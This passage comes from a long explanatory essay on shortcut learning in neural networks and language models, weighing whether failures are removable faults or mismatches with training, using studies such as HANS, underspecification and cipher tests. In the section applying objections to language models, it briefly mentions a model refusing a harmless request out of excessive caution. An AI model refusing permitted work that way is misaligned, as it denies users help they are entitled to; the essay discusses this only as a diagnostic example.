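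A network could have classified the training pictures correctly by at least three rules, using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the pictures favours one rule over the others. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training examples and on new examples from the same source, but fails when the source changes, while the intended solution keeps working. The usual test in machine learning therefore cannot reveal a shortcut, because it uses examples set aside at random from the training collection.

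Larger networks made similar mistakes. Some recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

Geirhos and colleagues trace such shortcuts to the learning process. Under the most common training objective, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual methods for adjusting parameters favour simple functions. Architecture also matters. A convolutional network could not have learned the rule about where stars appear, because it detects the same patterns at every position. Developers can therefore sometimes prevent a shortcut without collecting new data.

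More data of the same kind seldom removes a shortcut, because a larger collection of photographs will still show most cows on grass. "Broader training" has to mean more varied training, which is a stronger requirement than more training.

The definition also depends on somebody's intention, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Almost everyone would sort stars and moons by shape, but people might disagree about whether a chatbot should correct a mistake about the location of a church. People who disagree about the intended answer will also disagree about whether the model has a fault.

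### Word overlap in place of inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model might get this right by understanding the passive, or by accepting any second sentence whose words all appear in the first. A model that only matches words will also wrongly infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The actor was paid by the judge".

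McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, first checked how well this word-overlap rule fitted MNLI, a standard training collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. Among the pairs to which it applied, the rule was right for 2,158 and wrong for 261, a cue validity of 0.89. The validity rose to 0.95 when the second sentence was an unbroken run of words from the first, and was about the same when it was a complete grammatical unit of the first. Even the 261 exceptions gave a model little reason to drop the rule, because another shortcut could account for the 133 in which the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked.

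The researchers then built a test called HANS. For each of the three rules, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it does not, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, the best at the time. All four did well on MNLI's own test, and they were almost always correct on the HANS pairs where the shortcut was right. Where it was wrong, most scores were below 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BERT got none of the pairs right that only swapped subject and object, such as a doctor seeing a lawyer and a lawyer seeing a doctor.

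People also found the sentences somewhat hard. Crowd workers got 76 per cent of a sample right and linguists got 97 per cent. But the crowd workers scored about the same on both kinds of pair (75 and 77 per cent), so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain the models' lopsided errors.

A rule with a validity of 0.89 or more suits MNLI well, which fits the view that failures follow from training. McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs built like those in HANS, which enlarged the training set by about 8 per cent. Most of the models then did very well on HANS. BERT gave up the shortcut without doing worse on the original MNLI test, where its score rose slightly from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. Earlier research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it seems to have already had the information it needed, but training on MNLI had done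 little to make it use that information.

The result was different for a model that did not use word order. Its MNLI score fell from 72.4 to 66.0 per cent, and it still failed on the HANS pairs where order mattered. Word overlap may have been close to the best rule available to that model. Whether a shortcut is a fault that can be removed therefore depends partly on the model that learns it.

The extra training also had limits. When the researchers left some templates out of it, BERT handled certain missing ones well but scored zero on passive sentences that implied the second sentence. The only passives left in the extra data did not imply the second sentence, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to reject all passives. On an outside collection of sentences comparing people and animals, the extra training helped greatly with short sentences and modestly with long ones.

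### Equal scores, different rules

Networks trained in the same way can fail in different ways, so the training environment alone does not determine which shortcut a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The networks scored equally well on examples held back from the training data but behaved differently on stress tests, which change the inputs in ways that matter in practice. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

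A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models with roughly equal scores on held-out data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over another, so which one the developer gets depends on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which good scores and good behaviour conflict. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks may reflect information that the doctor had but the photograph does not show, so a network that ignored them would score worse on the training population. In an underspecified problem, a network that learned the right rule would score as well as networks that learned other rules.

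This supports the view that shortcuts are faults, because a better rule is often available without lowering the score. It also makes the fault harder to remove. Training for a higher score on the same kind of data does not push the network towards the better rule, so a developer has to test for the desired behaviour directly or build in a preference for it.

The finding also limits what anyone can infer from a model's training environment. An analyst who studied only the star and moon pictures could list shape, position and pixel count as candidates, but could not say which one a given network had learned. The failure still appears only when conditions change, so it is a "mismatch" in the sense used here, although D'Amour and colleagues treat underspecification as a separate problem. The networks in these experiments were much smaller than today's language models. Training a large model several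 times to compare random seeds is very expensive, and it is unclear how much of the variation remains at that scale.

### How many training tasks are enough

The best controlled evidence for variety comes from a problem much simpler than language. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers to predict numbers. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples. An example consisted of an input x, which was a list of eight numbers, and a target

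y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise.

A task is one set of values for the eight weights. These values stay the same throughout a prompt but aren't included in it, so the network has to infer them from the examples. The researchers drew M sets of weights from a normal distribution and trained a network on those tasks alone. They then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

They chose this problem because it has two known best strategies, one for each set of tasks. If the task is certain to be one of the M training tasks, the best method is an estimator called dMMSE. It checks how well each known task explains the examples and averages the known tasks accordingly. If the task could be any draw from the normal distribution, the best method is ridge regression, which fits new weights to the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero. With a single weight instead of eight, the two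 estimates are

- dMMSE: ŵ = p₁w⁽¹⁾ + … + p_M w⁽ᴹ⁾, where each pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σ(y − w⁽ⁱ⁾x)² / 2σ²) and the p's add up to 1
- ridge: ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

Here w⁽ⁱ⁾ is the weight in the i-th training task, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25 in the experiments. Suppose training included only the weights 0.5 and 2, and the new task has a weight of 1. After four examples with x = 1 and y = 1, dMMSE estimates 0.50, because 0.5 fits the examples far better than 2 does. Ridge estimates 4/4.25, or 0.94. After 16 such examples, ridge estimates 0.98, but dMMSE still estimates 0.50 and would continue to do so with more of them, because it considers only the weights that appeared in training.

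Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like dMMSE, predicting very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, the networks' predictions gradually moved closer to those of ridge regression.

Because the change was gradual, the researchers needed another way to locate a threshold. They kept the number of tasks fixed and trained the networks on two or four times as many examples of each. More training on the same tasks should make a network more specialised, and it did below a threshold somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Above that threshold, the extra examples brought the network closer to ridge. Training for twice as many steps gave the same threshold.

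This result counts against inferring a model's strategy directly from its training problem. The networks were trained to predict well on the training tasks, and dMMSE is the optimal way to do that. Above the threshold, they learned a strategy that had a higher training loss but worked better on new tasks. A defender of this inference could reply that a full analysis includes the learner's limits. Dalla Riva's penalty on distinctions, for example, would favour ridge once the list of tasks became too long to be worth keeping. Some results fit this reply. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and so did networks trained with a penalty on large parameters. However, the networks also beat a version of dMMSE that blurred the remembered tasks, so they were doing something better than remembering the list imprecisely.

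The threshold rose slowly as the problem grew. It was about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight weights, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. But making the small network wider or deeper also raised the threshold. A bigger learner may need more variety before it stops relying on what it has memorised, so increasing model size may not be enough on its own.

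All the new tasks were linear and came from the same normal distribution as the old ones, so the experiment did not test what a network would do if the relation between x and y were a curve. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and measure how diverse they are. Until someone can do this, nobody can tell in advance whether a language model's training is above or below the threshold for a particular skill.

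### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers they can check. In principle this should remove the cipher failures, because a model that shifts each letter separately doesn't need to guess the sentence.

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early model of this kind. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, who had run the original cipher experiments, soon tested it too. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they report that o1 did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks. For example, it scored 99.9 per cent when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, and 100 per cent when using the usual first letter.

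o1's accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On shift ciphers, it ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable, compared with 13 to 51 per cent for GPT-4. o1 therefore made about five-sixths fewer errors than GPT-4 on the most probable sentences, but only about two-fifths fewer on the least probable.

o1 seemed to do equally well on common and rare tasks partly because the questions were easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did worse with the rarer shift of 12 when the answer was an improbable sentence. Its reasoning also used far more tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, for the rare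 acronyms than for the common ones, although its accuracy was almost the same.

McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. The chain of thought is generated text, so the model's bias towards probable words can cause an error in an intermediate step. A model may also consider several lines of reasoning and prefer the one that ends in a plausible answer. They suggest adding components that involve no probabilistic judgement, such as a module that runs Python code, where a five-line program can decode nonsense as reliably as English.

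Nobody seems to have repeated the full test of answer probability on models from 2025 and 2026, so the size of the effect on current systems is unknown. Later studies cover parts of the question.

The rarity of the task now appears to matter much less, at least for ciphers. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4o decoded 79.5 per cent of the words. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini decoded 93.6 per cent on its lowest setting for reasoning effort and 98.4 per cent on its highest. In an earlier test, GPT-4 scored under 3 per cent on 22 of the 25 shifts, though it had to decode whole sentences and was not asked to work step by step. But all the words in the newer test came from the most probable group, so it could not show whether models do worse when the answer is improbable.

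On harder ciphers, models still make errors that lean towards familiar answers. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.1 texts in which an unknown scheme had replaced every letter. The original language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, but the model consistently guessed English. When the text was not in the Latin alphabet, the model proposed that someone had mapped English onto the other script. *CipherBank* (2025), whose tests included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, found frequent errors in decoding names, which are less predictable than ordinary words. A preference for probable answers would produce both results, but neither study compared probable and improbable answers at equal difficulty.

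Studies outside cryptography also find large gaps between familiar and unfamiliar problems.

- *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared ordinary probability exercises with counterintuitive ones, many of which needed only elementary mathematics. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the ordinary exercises and 0.59 on the others. Models with explicit reasoning were generally more robust.
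- *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models, both trained by reinforcement learning, problems whose stated rules contradicted well-known facts. The accuracy of the larger one fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent and that of the smaller from 64.2 to 36.0, and both tended to recite the fact they had memorised.
- *Think Before You Link* (2026) asked models to match names in a text to entries in a database. Reasoning alone made no significant difference on rare names, but it helped when the models could also search for information.

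The last result shows that more reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Reasoning can replace a guess when the model can get from the question to the answer by following a procedure, as with a cipher.

It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the written steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of a chain of thought barely reduced performance. Longer chains don't reliably lead to better answers either. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in Chinese, GLM-5.3 typically used 52,700 tokens per question, while Claude Opus 5, one of the two most accurate models, used 16,100. The same study found that three leading models scored within three points of one another on five of seven existing reasoning tests. A retest of the cipher effect would therefore need harder material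 than the sentences used in 2023, or current models might score too close to 100 per cent to reveal any difference.

### Proofs that nobody had written before

The most impressive evidence for this view comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 21 November, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis.

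No training text contained this proof. If language models succeeded only on problems that closely resembled their training data, they could not have contributed to it. The original cipher experiments never supported the claim that models are this limited.

How much the proof differs from familiar text is harder to judge. According to a number theorist whom Torres cites, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so many of its parts were well represented in print even though the whole was new. Claude also had expert help. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October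 are better evidence of what models do unaided, because most came from a single prompt.

Lean also changes when a preference for probable text does harm. A decoder that only estimates how well a word fits a coded message can output "own" instead of "owl", whereas a proof checker rejects every invalid step. A model may still lose time proposing familiar but invalid steps, but none can remain in the finished proof. A model's success with a checker therefore does not show that the model has lost the preference.

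Most open-ended work has no such checker, and often no agreed statement of what counts as success. Even for the Riemann hypothesis, the reviewers had to ask whether the formal statement meant the same as the informal one and whether the code proved that statement and no other. Mathematicians could settle these questions about the intended task because they had agreed on a definition long before. Someone who asks an assistant for a fair summary of a dispute has no comparable definition.

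One hope is that habits learned on checkable problems will carry over to open-ended work. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested this for logic. Everyday reasoning sometimes departs from textbook logic. For example, if a parent promises a child ice cream for tidying a room, the child will conclude that an untidy room means no ice cream, though this doesn't follow in formal logic. Reasoning models were almost perfect when the two kinds of reasoning agreed and substantially worse when they diverged. This may be because training on formal problems taught the models a new shortcut, which is to treat ordinary speech as a logic exercise.

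### What each view expects as training broadens

Both views are consistent with most of these results. On either view, models fail less often in conditions covered by their training, and the models of 2026 fail less often than those of 2023. The two views make different predictions about conditions that training leaves out.

| As training broadens | If shortcuts are removable faults | If failures follow from mismatch |
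|---|---|---|
| Conditions that training now covers | Fewer failures | Fewer failures |
| Conditions that it still leaves out | Fewer failures there too, once training is varied enough | Improvement only where the old strategies still fit |
| Failures that remain | Follow the difficulty of the task | Follow how rare the case was in training |
| New kinds of training | Add skills that carry over | May add new shortcuts |

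On rare tasks, o1 handled most uncommon variants about as well as common ones and o3-mini decoded nearly every shift, which favours the view that broader training and more reasoning remove shortcuts. However, o1's remaining errors were concentrated on improbable answers, as the mismatch account predicts. BERT's rejection of passives and the results on everyday logic also suggest that new training can bring new shortcuts. None of this evidence tracks a single measure across generations of models.

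A better comparison would keep a problem's difficulty constant and change only its familiarity. *MemoReason* (2026) takes this approach by keeping the task the same and changing whether the names in it are familiar or fictitious. Some earlier tests compared questions about real people or places with different questions about invented ones, so a gap in performance could have come from differences between the questions. If researchers ran a test like MemoReason on successive models, with problems hard enough to cause errors, the gap should close if shortcuts are faults, including for kinds of material that developers had not trained on, but should shrink mainly for the material that training had added if the mismatch account is right.

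Testing either prediction requires knowing beforehand what the training covered. Raventós and colleagues knew this because they had chosen the number of tasks themselves. With a commercial language model, a defender of broad training can blame any new failure on training that was not yet broad enough, and no result could prove that defender wrong without an independent measure of breadth.

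## The view that mismatch only redescribes failures

Sceptics raise a similar complaint against the mismatch account. On this account, a model succeeds when its strategy fits the environment and fails when the strategy does not fit. If "fit" means only success, the account explains nothing, and no failure could count against it. The complaint is much older than language models. Biologists raised it about evolution, and psychologists and philosophers later raised it about ecological rationality in people.

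### Adaptive stories

Any builder who rests a dome on round arches creates a tapering triangular space below the dome between each pair of neighbouring arches. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the mosaics suit these spaces so well that the architect might seem to have designed the spaces for them. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used these "spandrels" to argue that their colleagues saw adaptations where there might be only by-products.

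Gould and Lewontin accepted natural selection but objected to how biologists argued from it. Biologists would divide an organism into separate traits, assume that each one solved a problem posed by the environment, and tell a plausible story about how. If the story was false, they would look for another of the same kind. Evidence could therefore refute any one story but never the assumption that the trait was an adaptation. A trait may instead be a side effect of how the body grows, or may have spread by chance. Lewontin also objected to treating the environment as a fixed condition that organisms merely respond to, since they also change it.

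Such stories are easy to tell about human error. For example, people may be superstitious because, for their ancestors, overlooking a real pattern did more harm than seeing a false one. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay point out in *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (2014) that even a true story of this kind doesn't establish how a person reasons. One person may run from a rustle in the leaves because they are convinced a predator is there, while another may think a predator unlikely but run because staying would be disastrous if there were one. Only the first has a distorted belief, but evolution could have favoured running in either case.

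The charge does not hold against every adaptive explanation. Biologists predicted that Clark's nutcracker would have a good memory, and a test could have shown that they were wrong. The dispute is over whether "mismatch" ever leads to tests of this kind.

### Success as fit and failure as misfit

Someone can take any rule, collect the cases in which it gives the right answer, and call them its environment. The rule then fits that environment perfectly, because every mistake falls outside it. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, note that researchers who are free to describe the environment as they like can always find a simple heuristic that does well in it. For example, betting on the more famous tennis player works if fame correlates with winning and the person betting has heard of the right players. Once a researcher has specified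 these conditions, the rule's success is no surprise. *The roots of rationality* records a related worry, that without clear constraints a theorist could explain anything as optimal in some form.

A common defence of heuristics is that they shouldn't be blamed for failing when misused, just as a screwdriver shouldn't be blamed for breaking when someone uses it as a crowbar. This works for a screwdriver because its manufacturer decided what it was for. The corresponding purpose of an evolved heuristic is to solve the problems of an ancestral environment, which Boudry and colleagues, following earlier writers, call its "proper domain". Researchers can't observe that environment directly, and if they reconstruct it from the places where the heuristic works, their argument is circular.

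Researchers can answer this objection by naming the relevant features beforehand. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss do this for take-the-best, which they expect to succeed where validity falls steeply from one cue to the next. Todd and Brighton, in *Building the Theory of Ecological Rationality* (2015), regard a theory of when each heuristic works as the difference between their programme and a bag of tricks. But take-the-best also did well on average across data sets that mostly lacked steeply falling, or noncompensatory, weights. Researchers can therefore use such weights to predict success but cannot use their absence to predict failure, which is a serious gap because the mismatch account is mainly about failure.

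It is also unclear how good a fit has to be. Hertwig and colleagues doubt that a small mismatch makes a heuristic useless, as it would a key in a lock, and they leave measuring how much fit is enough to future research. Until someone measures this, a heuristic that is right 60 per cent of the time could count as either a fit or a misfit. Rich and colleagues insist on some minimum, because otherwise even an agent that never chose a satisfactory action would count as ecologically rational.

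### The selection problem

Even a complete description of the environment would not be enough to predict what someone does if they know several heuristics. Suppose a person can guess the winner of a tennis match by picking either the more famous player or the one with more recent wins. When these rules disagree, one of them will match whatever the person answers. A researcher can therefore explain the answer afterward, but can't predict it without knowing which rule the person will use.

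*Smart people who make simple heuristics work* (Wallin and Gärdenfors, 2000), a commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer's programme, raised this problem. Wallin and Gärdenfors welcomed the work on simple heuristics but argued that the real skill is choosing the right heuristic and cues. In the published examples, the researchers had picked situations that suited the heuristics and used cues that others had already selected, mostly in statistics textbooks. In ordinary life, people have to find the cues themselves and often never learn whether they made the best decision. Wallin and Gärdenfors suspect that people look for causal connections instead of counting how often a cue has been right. If so, a theory based on cue validity leaves out much of the thinking that makes a heuristic work.

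Supporters have offered several answers, and Sweers reviews some of them in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (2015). One is that often only one or a few heuristics can be used. For example, a person who recognises both players can't choose by recognition. Another is that people may have a higher-order heuristic for choosing among the others. In 2006 Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed that people learn to favour whichever strategy has worked before, and their experiments suggested that people do. But Sweers finds that supporters haven't clearly committed to any of these answers, and cites critics who think the gap makes the theory hard to test.

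Hertwig and colleagues still treat strategy selection as an open question. They add other possible answers, such as learning from other people, and suggest that some heuristics could serve as a fallback when nobody knows which one suits the situation. Their evidence includes a computer tournament in which ten strategies played one another in 969 environments of simple games. One strategy, which chose the action with the highest average payoff as if the opponent moved at random, did well in a wide range of environments. It also beat the Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard solution, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. A good fallback makes a wrong choice of heuristic less harmful, but it does not help a researcher predict which heuristic a particular person will use.

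### How hard it is to acquire heuristics that fit

Supporters could reply that evolution or learning has already matched people's heuristics to their surroundings. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) asked whether any process of adaptation could do this reliably. They proved that finding a collection of heuristics that fits an environment is computationally intractable in general, even though a heuristic is easy to use once someone has it.

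Rich and colleagues restate the theorem and give a simpler proof. In their model, an environment is a list of situations. In each one, some cues are present and others absent, and some actions are satisfactory. A heuristic is an ordered list of cues, each paired with an action. The agent takes the action paired with the first cue that applies, or a default action if none does. A "toolbox" contains one or more heuristics and a selector, which works in the same way but picks a heuristic. The ecological rationality of a toolbox is

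er = situations in which it picks a satisfactory action / all situations.

The problem is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches a given minimum value of er.

With two actions, a single heuristic that uses each of ten yes-or-no cues once can take 10! × 2¹⁰ × 2¹¹ forms, or about 7.6 trillion. The factors count the possible orders of the cues, whether the heuristic looks for the presence or absence of each, and which action it assigns to each cue and to the default. The proof shows that a quick method for finding toolboxes would also solve another problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. The number of candidates alone would not show that the search is hard, because a method might skip nearly all of them.

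That problem resembles placing fire stations in at most k of a district's villages so that every village has a station or borders a village that does. The placement problem becomes a search for a heuristic if an emergency in each village counts as a situation and the cue "near X" is present in village X and the villages that border it. The right action is to send help if the emergency is inside the district, but not if it is outside, where none of the cues is present. A heuristic with k cues can then be right every time only if the k villages it names would also work as station sites. Anyone who could always find such a heuristic quickly could also always place the stations quickly.

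"Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Under that assumption, no quick method exists for the fire stations. The theorem holds for any fixed minimum of er above zero, so the difficulty does not come from demanding perfection.

Rich and colleagues also show that the problem stays intractable when a suitable toolbox is guaranteed to exist, and even when an agent starts with a well-adapted toolbox and the environment changes by only one event, situation or action. Such a small change may require rearranging the whole toolbox, so a process that improves it in small steps can get stuck.

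Supporters of heuristics had long criticised theories based on logic and probability for requiring impossible amounts of computation. In *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), a Radboud University announcement of the result, Iris van Rooij, one of the researchers, said the supporters of heuristics had now lost their lead. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) proved similar results for two rival theories that also rely on evolution to supply an efficient mind. Classical rationality avoids this problem because evolution would only have to supply one general procedure, such as comparing every possible action and taking the best. But the mind would then face an intractable computation for every decision.

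The theorem leaves open whether people have good heuristics, because it concerns a guarantee of success across all possible environments, and real ones may be easier. Sweers found that limiting the size of the toolbox was not enough to make the search manageable. It became manageable when the environment contained few pieces of information, or few groups of perfectly correlated ones, and also offered few actions. It is not obvious that everyday life meets these conditions. People might also have found good heuristics by luck, but Rich and colleagues compare this to explaining 100 tails in a row from a fair coin by luck. Supporters of ecological rationality therefore cannot assume that heuristics fit their environment just because adaptation has gone on for a long time.

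### Explaining why a structure exists

Hertwig and colleagues accept part of the sceptics' case. They concede that, although researchers have a growing catalogue of environmental structures that favour particular heuristics, simply listing structures makes it harder to predict where a heuristic will work. A catalogue also makes the structures seem stable, when they may be changing. Hertwig and colleagues propose that researchers explain what produces a structure and use that explanation to predict when it will disappear.

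Their example is that large rewards tend to be unlikely. Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, found this pattern in every area they examined, including roulette, life insurance, scientific publishing and artificial insemination. Someone who knows the pattern can estimate an unknown chance of winning from the size of the prize. If a bet costs l and may win g, the estimate is l/(l + g), so a €1 bet that may win €99 has an estimated chance of 1 in 100.

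Pleskac, Conradt and colleagues (2021), in *The ecology of competition*, explain the pattern with a principle from biology called the ideal free distribution. If competitors can tell where the returns are best and can move there freely, they will spread out in proportion to the resources. Suppose a place has n competitors and m items, each of size s, and let p be a competitor's chance of getting an item. Then

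- n ∝ s × m, because competitors spread in proportion to the total amount of the resource
- p ∝ m / n, because they share the items in that place
- p ∝ m / (s × m) = 1/s.

The number of items cancels out, and the chance of success falls as the size of the reward rises.

Suppose two lakes hold 20 fish each, and the fish weigh 1 kg each in the first lake and 4 kg each in the second. If 200 anglers divide in proportion to the total weight of fish, which is 20 kg and 80 kg, 40 go to the first lake and 160 to the second. When no angler catches more than one fish, the chance of a catch is 20/40, or 0.5, at the first lake and 20/160, or 0.125, at the second. The heavier fish weigh four times as much, but an angler is a quarter as likely to catch one, so the average catch is 0.5 kg per angler at both lakes and nobody gains by moving.

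The derivation also shows where the pattern should break down. If the anglers have only just arrived and are split evenly, 100 to a lake, the chance of a catch is 0.2 at both. An angler who assumes that big fish must be hard to get will underestimate the chance at the second lake. For the same reason, a newly forming market should lack the pattern until competitors have had time to spread out. The pattern should flatten if competitors are bad at telling rich places from poor ones. It should not appear when a resource is unlimited, like air, because nobody has to compete for it. Pleskac and colleagues identify eight conditions that affect the pattern. A researcher can check them before seeing whether anyone's estimates are wrong, which answers the charge of circularity for this heuristic.

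In *Exploiting Risk–Reward Structures in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), Leuker, Pachur and colleagues tested whether people pick up such a pattern without being taught it. Participants first named prices at which they would sell various gambles. High payoffs came with low probabilities for one group and with high probabilities for another, while for a third group payoffs and probabilities were unrelated. Nobody pointed out the relationship or gave feedback. Participants then chose between a sure amount and a larger amount with an unknown probability. When the uncertain payoff was high, those who had seen high payoffs paired with high probabilities chose it about three times in five, compared with about one time in five for those who had seen the opposite pairing. Participants had more trouble learning that high payoffs were likely, perhaps because they rarely meet this pattern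 outside a laboratory.

This experiment shows that people can learn a structure that researchers built, but it does not test the explanation of why the structure exists in markets. Pleskac and colleagues came closer to testing it. According to Hertwig and colleagues, people's beliefs about their chances of obtaining rewards, such as money or a rental apartment, had the properties that the theory predicts and changed with the environment they had experienced. But these results are about beliefs, so someone would still have to measure rewards and success rates in new markets to find out whether those markets lack the pattern.

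### The objections applied to language models

Adaptive stories are at least as easy to tell about language models as about animals. If a chatbot gives needlessly long answers, the cause might be the web pages in its pre-training data, the people who rated its answers in post-training, or the tests its developers used to choose between versions. The effects of these stages overlap, so when one story fails, another is usually available. In the cipher experiments, for example, GPT-4 did not do best with the most common shift. A defender of the frequency account could add that short shifts are easier to learn. That may be true, but with enough such additions the account could fit almost any ranking.

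Lewontin's objection to treating the environment as fixed also applies to language models. Developers write new training material in response to the failures of earlier models, so a model's training environment depends partly on how its predecessors behaved.

Undisclosed training data make it harder to specify the environment. McCoy and colleagues, for example, had to use public web text in place of GPT-4's training data. When a prediction based on such a substitute fails, nobody can tell whether the theory or the substitute was wrong. Even if the training data were known, researchers would still have to specify the tasks the model is used for, and users keep finding new ones.

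The selection problem may be worse for models than for people, because nobody has a list of a large network's heuristics. A model may also switch strategies based on details that seem irrelevant to the task, such as whether someone uses it through a chat page or an API. Different strategies may produce the same behaviour, as with the two people who run from the rustling leaves. A model that refuses a harmless request may have misclassified it as dangerous, or may have learned to refuse whenever there is even a slight chance of danger. Developers would need different training to correct each of these.

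The computational result matters less here. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, and Rich and colleagues warn that processes of this kind can get stuck, so nobody should assume that a trained model has found the heuristics that fit best. But developers can measure how often a model succeeds, and many models clearly do well on the tasks they were trained for. Reasoning models also don't rely entirely on ready-made heuristics, since they can work through a problem when it comes up. They do some of the work while answering that training would otherwise have to do, much as classical rationality gives the mind work that evolution would otherwise do.

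Two of the objections, the charge of storytelling and the problem of specifying the environment, are much weaker when researchers can inspect or alter the training data. Nobody can examine or change the conditions in which human reasoning evolved. But McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen could measure the validity of word overlap in MNLI without reference to the models' errors, and then test their explanation by changing the training examples. Dalla Riva did the same kind of test with brackets in code. In both cases, changing the data altered the models' behaviour. If that behaviour had been a by-product of something else, such as the network's architecture, the change should have made little difference. Both objections remain strong for outsiders who study commercial models, though a developer could run the same experiments privately.

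Access to the data helps less with the selection problem. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen knew which examples they had added, yet only further testing suggested that BERT had learned to reject passive sentences. Researchers do have one advantage over psychologists, because they can test the same model on thousands of variants of a question, changing one cue at a time, without earlier trials affecting its answers.

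The remedy that Hertwig and colleagues propose also applies here. For the model that learned to prefer the longer of two answers, the cue's validity in training does not show where length will stop being useful. But if the right answers were longer because the question writers added qualifications to make them strictly true, length should remain a good cue in other tests written the same way. It should become useless once an editor has made the answers equally informative or padded the wrong ones. A researcher could write down both predictions before showing the model any new questions.

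## How to tell which shortcuts depend on the training data

Predicting where answer length will stop being useful is only worthwhile if the model relies on length and its training questions are the reason. These are separate claims, because a model may never pick up a regularity in its training set, and it may have a bias that comes from its architecture or from another stage of training. A shortcut depends on the training data if the model would not have learned it from data without the regularity.

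Correlations between accuracy and word counts are the weakest evidence that a shortcut depends on the training data. Test pairs that differ only in the cue are stronger evidence, and retraining on altered data is the most convincing. Tracing an answer to particular documents is an attempt to estimate the result of retraining without actually retraining, so it is reliable only to the extent that it agrees with retraining. Inspecting the network can reveal which rule it learned, but usually not where the rule came from.

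### Counting terms in the training text

The cheapest method is to count how often the terms in each test question appear in the training text, then check whether accuracy rises with the count. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and a public training collection, the Pile. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and ranked the questions by how often the first number occurs in the Pile. Their measure was

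performance gap = accuracy for the most frequent tenth − accuracy for the least frequent tenth.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9 per cent of the multiplications correctly, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2 per cent and the gap was 16.8 points. Someone who can multiply by 24 can also multiply by 23, but GPT-J's accuracy on these two numbers differed by more than 20 points. Lack of exposure doesn't obviously explain this, since even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times.

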